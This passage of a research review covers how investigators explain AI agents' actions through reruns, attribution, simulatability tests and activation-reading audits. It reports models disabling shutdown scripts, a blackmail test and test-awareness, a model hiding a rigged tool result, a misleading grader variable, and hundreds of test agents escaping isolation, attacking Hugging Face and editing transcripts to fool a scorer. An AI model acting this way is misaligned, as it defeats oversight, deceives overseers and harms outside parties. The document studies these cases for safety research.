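But reusing the random numbers does not make a model insensitive to trivial edits. Llama 3 wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and ends up alone. When the name was changed to Maeve and the story was regenerated with the same random numbers, the first few sentences stayed nearly the same, but the captain was reunited with her lost love. Each random number is also tied to a position in the text. If deleting the memory note makes the agent's reasoning one word longer, each later number applies to a different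 word than before, which makes it less clear what "the same luck" means.

### Finding the passage that matters

An agent's context may contain hundreds of passages, and rerunning the agent without each of them would take too long. Qian and colleagues narrow the search by calculating how likely the model was to take the same action at earlier points in its record. Let $C_{\le i}$ be the record up to entry $i$ and $a$ the action to explain. The gain from entry $i$ is

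$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i-1}).$$

Suppose a refund has a probability of 0.02 after the operator's instruction, 0.40 after the memory note and 0.80 after the customer's message. The note's gain is $\log(0.40/0.02) = 3.0$ and the message's is $\log(0.80/0.40) = 0.7$. These values depend on the order of the entries. If the customer's message had come first and raised the probability to 0.10, its gain would have been 1.6 and the note's 2.1. Qian and colleagues reasonably argue that a method for agents should respect the order in which things happened, but this means that a gain does not measure how much an entry matters in general.

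They then score the sentences in the entries with large gains. For a sentence $s$ in entry $i$, they calculate what is lost by removing it and how well it supports the action by itself:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s),$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}).$$

The score is the sum of Drop and Hold. Using both helps when the context contains duplicates. Suppose the memory holds two rewarded refunds, and removing either one leaves the probability at 0.80. Both then have a Drop of zero, the same as a sentence about the shop's opening hours. But if either refund alone gives a probability of 0.60, its Hold is $-0.29$, while the opening hours alone might give 0.10 and a Hold of $-2.08$. Both refunds therefore rank far above the irrelevant sentence.

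Qian and colleagues tested the method on nine trajectories from Llama 3.1 70B, eight on tasks they designed and one on a task from GAIA. In one case, an agent told to be extremely frugal had advised a user against buying an expensive laptop. The user bought it anyway and reported that it had paid off. The agent then recommended a $1,000 chair. The user's report had the largest gain, and the top sentence was about earning $800 with the laptop. In the GAIA case, the agent wrongly answered "Belarus", and the method traced this to an early search result with the word "Belarusian" in its title.

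For a numerical test, five people marked the sentences they thought had most influenced each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The method averaged 0.944 on whether its top sentence was among them, compared with 0.833 for removing each sentence in turn. The test covered nine trajectories, so that difference amounts to one case.

More importantly, the test measures agreement with what people find plausible. If the agent had recommended the chair because of a quirk in the formatting, and the method had correctly identified that quirk, the test would have counted this as a mistake. Qian and colleagues also score each sentence in a context that stops at the entry containing it. If the memory note comes before the customer's message, they are measuring the note's effect on an agent that has not yet received that message. The method is probably best used to choose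 what to change, with reruns afterwards to check the result. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary user of a commercial agent may not have.

### Resampling the reasoning and editing the instructions

Investigators can also vary the agent's own reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this for mathematical problems in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They cut off a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and compared the final answers with those it gave when the sentence was kept. The model often wrote the missing sentence again in other words, so they counted only continuations that began with a sentence that meant something different. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than those that carried out calculations.

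One advantage of this approach is that the model writes the alternatives itself, so they are sentences it could have produced. If the shop's agent issued refunds in 80% of runs after "refunds have worked well before" and in 30% when it wrote something else, that sentence would be a good place to intervene. To find out what led the agent to write it, the shop would still have to go back further and vary the note. Maths problems also have no customers or tools that respond differently to each attempt.

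In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind edited an agent's instructions to test whether it was resisting shutdown to preserve itself. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran their own version of the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After reading its reasoning, they suspected that it was putting the maths problems first, so they edited the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority. Gemini stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini after the same edit.

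This is good evidence that the behaviour depended on how the instructions ranked the two goals, and getting it took only a few sentences of new text. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because adding an instruction can stop a behaviour even if the lack of that instruction didn't cause it. Telling the shop's agent never to issue refunds would stop the refunds whether the memory note or the customer's irritation had caused them. An edit that kept the conflicting instructions but made the shutdown apply to a different program would separate the two explanations better.

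Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to. The rate depended both on how clear the instruction was and on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. So ambiguous instructions may explain the original cases but not every case.

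### When an action changes everything after it

So far the question has been why the agent made one choice. People may also want to know how a bad outcome could have been avoided, and that involves everything that happened after the choice. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for an alternative sequence of actions that would have led to a better outcome while differing from the real one in at most $k$ places. If $a_t$ is the real action at step $t$ and $a'_t$ the alternative, the condition is

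$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}[a_t \ne a'_t] \le k.$$

With $k = 1$, the explanation for the shop might be that everything would have gone well if the agent had tracked the parcel at its third step. This identifies the mistake but doesn't explain why the agent made it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues apply the Gumbel method to the environment. They infer the chance events of the actual case and ask what would have happened after a different action, given the same chance events. Their algorithm always finds the best answer, but it needs a manageable list of possible situations and the probabilities of moving between them. They applied it to data from cognitive behavioural therapy, using a few broad categories. Nobody could write such a list for open-ended conversations with customers. A related idea in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, is to find a similar situation in which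 the agent would act differently. This has the same difficulty. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied it only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

When several parties act in turn, it also helps to know how a change would have had its effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a drug to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

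The researchers divide this effect into two parts. They keep the original treatment at step 10 but replace all later decisions with those the clinician and the AI would have made after the override. This change alone raises the chance of success by 0.374, so a little less than half of the benefit would have come from different later decisions. The other 0.446 comes from the override's effect on the patient's condition.

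A similar calculation could show whether tracking the parcel would have satisfied the customer because of what the agent said next or because the parcel was about to arrive. But the result depends on a simulator and on an assumption about how chance events carry over from the actual run to the counterfactual one. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that different models can fit all the observed data and still give different counterfactual results.

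Investigators can calculate what a language-model agent would have done much more precisely than how its environment would have responded. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a procedure for an agent that controls a system in response to a user's request. The software edits the request, recovers the random numbers from the original run, and reruns the agent with them to get its new actions. A model of the environment then predicts how the system would have responded, and the agent writes a new report. The agent's random numbers are known exactly because the software generated them, but investigators have to infer the environment's, so any error in the environment model carries over into the final report.

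*ToolAnchor* (2026) uses the real environment's response instead of simulating it. It takes a failed task, replaces one decision while leaving the history before it unchanged, carries out the new action and lets the agent continue from there. The method is meant for training agents, but an investigator could also use it to test whether a particular decision caused a task to fail.

That works only if the environment can return to its earlier state. The shop can't return a customer to the moment before a refund, and it must not send up to 30 real payments during 60 reruns. It could instead connect the agent to a copy of its systems and replay the recorded results of earlier tool calls, which are enough up to the disputed choice. But if the agent then tracks the parcel when the original run did not, the shop has no recorded result to replay and has to invent a delivery date or look up one that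 may have changed since.

After that point, the two runs diverge too far to match step by step, as in Aghzal and colleagues' web study. The shop can still compare overall results, such as how often the customer leaves satisfied.

Even at a single decision point, an edit can change more than the investigators intended. If they delete the memory note but leave a sentence that refers to it, the agent may notice that something is missing and act more cautiously. Deleting the note also shortens the context and moves everything after it. The story of Captain Maeve suggests that these side effects could matter. Investigators can control for them by instead deleting a note of the same length about something irrelevant, such as a change of address. If that lowers the refund rate from 0.80 to 0.75, the shop can attribute most of the original fall to the memory note's content. If the rate falls to 0.30,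 the agent is reacting mainly to the deletion itself.

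## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the model will do

The shop could end up with several explanations of the same refund. The agent might write that the customer sounded upset. An engineer with a sparse autoencoder might find that a feature for dissatisfaction was active, while reruns might suggest that the memory note led to the refund. To choose between these explanations, the shop needs a standard for judging them, and people often confuse three such standards.

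An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, predictive if it helps someone forecast what the agent will do in other situations, and true of the mechanism if it describes what the model computed. "The agent refunds customers who sound upset" would convince most people. It might also predict refunds well, if complaints and the memory note tend to occur together, and still be wrong about the cause. "Heads in layers 20 and 22 raised the score for `issue_refund`" could be true of the mechanism without helping anyone predict how the agent will treat the next customer.

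*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) uses "faithful" only for explanations that accurately represent the model's reasoning, and points out that researchers have no true explanations to compare them with. Plausibility is much easier to measure but is little evidence that an explanation is faithful. Many researchers therefore test whether explanations predict what the model will do, and some call this faithfulness too.

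### Predicting with and without the explanation

Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. In the first, a predictor $P$ sees the original input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a changed input $x_{\text{cf}}$, and predicts the new answer. In the second, it also receives the explanation $e$:

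$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}).$$

The predictor can be a person or another language model. Researchers then run the original model on the changed input and count how often the predictions in each phase were right. They need the first phase because some behaviour is easy to predict without an explanation. For example, a predictor can easily guess that the shop's agent won't issue a refund to someone who asks about opening hours.

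Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the normalized simulatability gain is 0.3. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor.

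The test can at least detect very bad explanations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Predictions based on these justifications scored 38.2, compared with 83.4 for predictions based on the model's normal explanations.

A language model used as the predictor, though, may ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a predictor that always gave the correct occupation would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task and the names of the categories. They were apparently making some of the same mistakes as the classifier, without any information about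 it. For a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a sensible explanation of "dentist" that mentioned teeth and dental degrees led to the same average score as a poor one that mentioned professors and scholarship.

Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class_0" created a different problem, because the explanation that scored best revealed only which occupation each label stood for and nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing more often on the classifier's errors, where general knowledge helps least.

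### Investigating odd behaviour automatically

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on surprising behaviour. Its pipeline, CHIVE, searches for such behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates each case by editing the prompt. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and about 9% come from transcripts with tools or operator instructions.

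The pipeline first samples 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. The question stays the same so that measurements are comparable. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. An independent language-model judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

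In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short program that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is actually 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently led to this mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 responses when the agent renamed them `a` and `b`. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error rate was about 57%. Adding a comment to the original program that explained what the parameters really did only reduced the error rate to about 73%.

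Another case is more like the refund. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool to look up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour, so an irrelevant default value had determined what the model did.

Running the language models that investigate a case costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. That would be cheap for investigating a disputed refund, although an agent's longer context would raise the price. The final explanations are less certain than the experiments behind them, and Karvonen and colleagues don't treat them as ground truth. They test interpretability tools only against the measured effects of the edits.

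### Tools that read activations did not help

From each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues took up to two edits that had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and up to two that had changed it by no more than 15. They left out edits with effects in between, so chance is less likely to have determined the right answer. A predictor agent then saw the transcript and one edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 points.

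Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The others were a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
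|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning. Allowing more tool calls or showing more of the transcript's activations made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

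The tools did affect Opus's predictions, changing its answer for 8% to 16% of the edits, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. In the Twitch case, the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked "xqc" because he is one.

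Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools seldom link cause to effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt the edit would change and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions the predictor chose to read stated the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases. For the shop, such a tool might report "high satisfaction scores" at one token and "issuing a refund" at another, both of which an investigator could already read in the log.

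This could explain why similar tools do help in auditing games like the one with the 52 invented biases. Training a model to have a secret habit can leave traces in its activations that don't match anything in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In natural cases, the cause is often an ordinary part of the context, as the memory note would be.

Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, not confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether good hypotheses could be found without the tool, using four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This suggests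 that good hypotheses are not usually hard to come up with, but it does not show that the tool is useless for finding them, since somebody still has to notice the behaviour.

### How far the negative result extends

In a blog post on the research, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why the result may not carry over to Anthropic's pre-release audits, which use similar tools. First, most behaviours in their test were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Auditors study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more clearly. Second, auditors often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it considered a way around its permissions legitimate, rather than about what would have changed its behaviour.

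They also point out a weakness in the second reason. The claim about permissions is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the workaround illegitimate, and that is a counterfactual. They advise treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence and verifying them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. Most published case studies from audits also don't report how much an investigator could have learned from the transcript alone.

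The refund resembles the behaviours in CHIVE more than a plot to fool a grader, so neither reason helps much with it. But the test covered only tools that read activations, and it didn't include attribution graphs. The researchers excluded steering and activation patching because anyone who could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The prompts had at most 8,000 characters, so the result doesn't show whether the tools would be more useful when a transcript is too long to read carefully.

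Room for improvement may also have been limited, since some effects might be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Anyone who can run the experiment doesn't need a prediction, so the evaluation is a stand-in for cases where no clean experiment exists, such as determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

### Training a model to predict itself

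The same experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own transcripts and asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 answers and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

They tested whether the skill carried over to a task absent from the training data. In one version, a user describes a personal conflict, adds an opinion about who was at fault, and asks for a verdict. The model must say whether its verdict would change without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it recognised 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and wrongly answered yes in 9% of the others. The larger model had always answered no, and training only raised its recognition rate to 11%, with no false alarms. On exam questions with a planted hint, the larger model's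 recognition rate rose from 19% to 45%. Qwen3-8B recognised 83% but gave false alarms in 53% of the other cases.

On new cases from CHIVE, both trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. They did much better than the untrained models, but that doesn't mean they had learned to introspect. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, in a narrower test with planted hints. If Karvonen and colleagues' result holds for larger models, the shop could train a separate model on its agent's reruns and get predictions as good as the agent's own.

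Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### What the model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The shop can't rely on this text alone to explain what the model does. In one CHIVE case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought included a remark that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the start of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity was a plausible reason for the choice, but the show's position in the list mattered much more.

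Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and checking whether a model that changes its answer admits that the hint influenced it. Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 by showing that models can interpret evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems fixed in advance. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

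*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time according to one automatic classifier and 82.6% according to another. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the classifiers differed by 43 percentage points. The ranking of the models was fairly stable, but a law requiring "80% faithful reasoning" would be meaningless unless it specified the classifier. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between runs, so a single run isn't enough to determine whether they are faithful.

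Researchers can train models to be more open about how hints influence their answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. This improved detection of a hint's influence by 35 points, but the improvement was only 2 points for more general changes to the question, and the training did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. The trained model may also follow hints as readily as before, since the method rewards it for admitting their influence, not for resisting it.

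Progress on such tests doesn't guarantee that newer models are easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mayne and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations in general. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and asked for a yes-or-no decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case. Every model's explanations made these predictions more accurate, by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

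Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, which they interpret as a sign of self-knowledge. But the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so a different model could supply most of what made the explanations predictive. An explanation can therefore do well on this test even if it reflects little of what happened inside the model.

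Karvonen and colleagues, by contrast, found that untrained models' explanations did not help predictors. They suggest the tasks may be the reason. When a decision is based on eight or ten listed facts, only a few things could have mattered, while in a long conversation hundreds could have. On that view, the bank might learn something from its agent's explanation of a loan refusal if the agent works from a short form, but the shop should expect to learn less from its agent's explanation of the refund.

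### Asking the model what would have changed its mind

A more specific request is for the smallest change that would have reversed the model's decision. For a rejected loan applicant, that might be the lowest income at which the agent would have recommended approval. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on this, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. The researchers obtained each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed.

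When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that reversed the decision, but the change was far larger than necessary. For example, when asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house the data allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the models made changes that were too small, and on the income task the average share of counterfactuals that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the exact minimum 15% of the time, and no model did so in more than 32% of cases on any task.

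Random variation does not explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Thinking longer before answering didn't seem to help. Newer models may do better, but the tasks were much simpler than an agent's. They involved a handful of numbers, while the shop's agent has thousands of words.

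Both kinds of error would matter to the bank's applicant. "You would have been approved with an income of €300,000" is probably true but useless, and "with €500 more" would be harmful if it were false, because the applicant might reapply because of it. A bank that wants to offer the kind of counterfactual the EU Court of Justice had in mind should change the data and rerun the model rather than rely on the model's own estimate.

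### Do explanations help people?

Most of these tests use language models as predictors, although the explanations are meant for people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a modified version, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation and then after seeing it. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some do.

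The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations thus did much more to convince people than to inform them, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent. Some of the small gain in accuracy may also have come from the volunteers considering each question a second time.

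The effect depended on the type of question. Accuracy rose by six points when the modified question included extra background facts, and fell by two points when GPT-3.5 wrote the modification. The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, people had to guess, and some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

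Language models benefited much more from the same kinds of explanation. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A tool that helps Opus 4.8 predict an agent may therefore not help the shop's staff, and vice versa.

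GPT-4 was not acting as an agent in this study, and its explanations gave reasons for an answer instead of naming a change that would have altered it. Hong and Roth's results therefore don't show whether counterfactual explanations would help people predict an agent's actions, let alone correct them. To find out, the shop could show some staff the results of the reruns with and without the memory note, and show others only the log. It could then ask both groups which of the next hundred conversations will end in an unwarranted refund and what they would change to prevent it.

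## What has been learned from deployed systems

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, did not help predictors in the CHIVE experiments, but Anthropic uses them to audit models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Did the model suspect a test?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion of a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model did suspect a test, its good behavior is weaker evidence of how it would act in a real situation.

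Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one. If an automatic grader found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions, they counted the transcript as test-aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had marked by hand.

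In a comparison of 16 evaluations with ordinary use, only two of 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On ten of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The researchers also steered the model along a direction computed from two matched prompts, one of which said the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all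 eleven, though several differences were within noise.

The steering result is partly circular because the researchers added a direction for "this is a test" to the activations and then checked whether a tool that reads activations would report it. Rewriting the prompts avoids that problem but also removes the benchmark's format, so the descriptions might mention tests less often only because the text looks less like a test. The researchers partly addressed this by designing the grader to ignore descriptions that mention only the format.

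They claim only that the measure moves in the right direction, not that a rate of 20% means the model believes it is in a test a fifth of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because a random sample of 50 tokens out of several thousand can miss the passage that mentions the test. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such passages showed no sign of awareness. An investigator who sampled the shop agent's log this way could easily miss the decision to issue a refund.

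Whether suspicion was the reason Opus left Kyle alone is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would have to remove the suspicion and count how often the model then blackmailed him.

### An ignored tool result and a wrong language

Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored what a tool returned in the audit. In the published example, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

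The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model reported the result. The researchers take this to mean that the model detected the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

They then made an attribution graph, which supported the account of the early answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's output. The graph is useful corroboration because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder, but it estimates effects from gradients. A stronger test would be to suppress the early answer and check whether Opus then reported 492.

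A finding like this could help the shop if its agent looked up a parcel and then issued a refund as if it hadn't. The log would record the lookup and the refund, but not whether the agent had overlooked the result or preferred an earlier guess.

The audit also explained why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote any of it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not really an English speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and later found such examples.

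Here the researchers used the autoencoder only to suggest where to look, so the details it made up did little harm. But they could follow up on the suggestion only because Anthropic has the training data, which a bank or shop using the finished model does not have.

### Claims in later system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes a training task that the model had to complete without using macros. The model used one anyway, and its script set a variable called `No_macro_used` to "True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions contained explicit reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

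That evidence is observational. The researchers did run an experiment on a related behaviour, but in a much simpler setting and with Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, while the operator's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number when the formula was present and always gave an odd one when it was removed.

The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They had the autoencoder turn both versions back into activations and used the difference as a steering direction. Adding this direction at that single token produced more odd numbers than adding a random one. This is fairly good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its answer, but it doesn't establish why Mythos Preview wrote its misleading variable. The behaviour also depended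 on the size of the reward and on small numerical differences in the computation, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Karvonen and colleagues quote another observational claim from a recent card, that "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". They regard causal conclusions from such readings as only suggestive. They add that investigators often take the readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may be quite different from an intention to deceive.

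### Explaining what 700 agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents it had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Although the incident happened in testing rather than in a deployed product, the investigators faced the same problems as anyone trying to explain a deployed agent's actions, on a much larger scale.

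*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The three worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' raw chains of thought, and from 1.2 million entries on the message board the agents had improvised.

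The investigators needed three visits to get these records. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. To check the final set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 messages and the responsible agent for six more, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor who receives logs from the company under investigation could use the same kind of check.

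Nobody could have read all this text in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search it. The model listed the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found an interest in how the test's scorer worked in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. It judged interest in the scorer to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators spot-checked the model's work where they could, but had no time to examine these classifications in detail.

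Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had found a way to produce the expected answers without solving them. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The attack would make no sense to someone who knew how the test worked but not what the agents assumed about it.

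Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an action, as the tests with planted hints showed, but in this case the agents' behaviour fits what they wrote. Many of them worked hard to alter their own transcripts, which would have been pointless unless they expected something to read the transcripts. This makes the explanation more credible but cannot establish any particular agent's motive.

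Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst is a weakness because it had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They didn't catch it lying but cannot rule that out. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free, and few banks or shops would spend that much to explain an incident.

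### When the record itself is false

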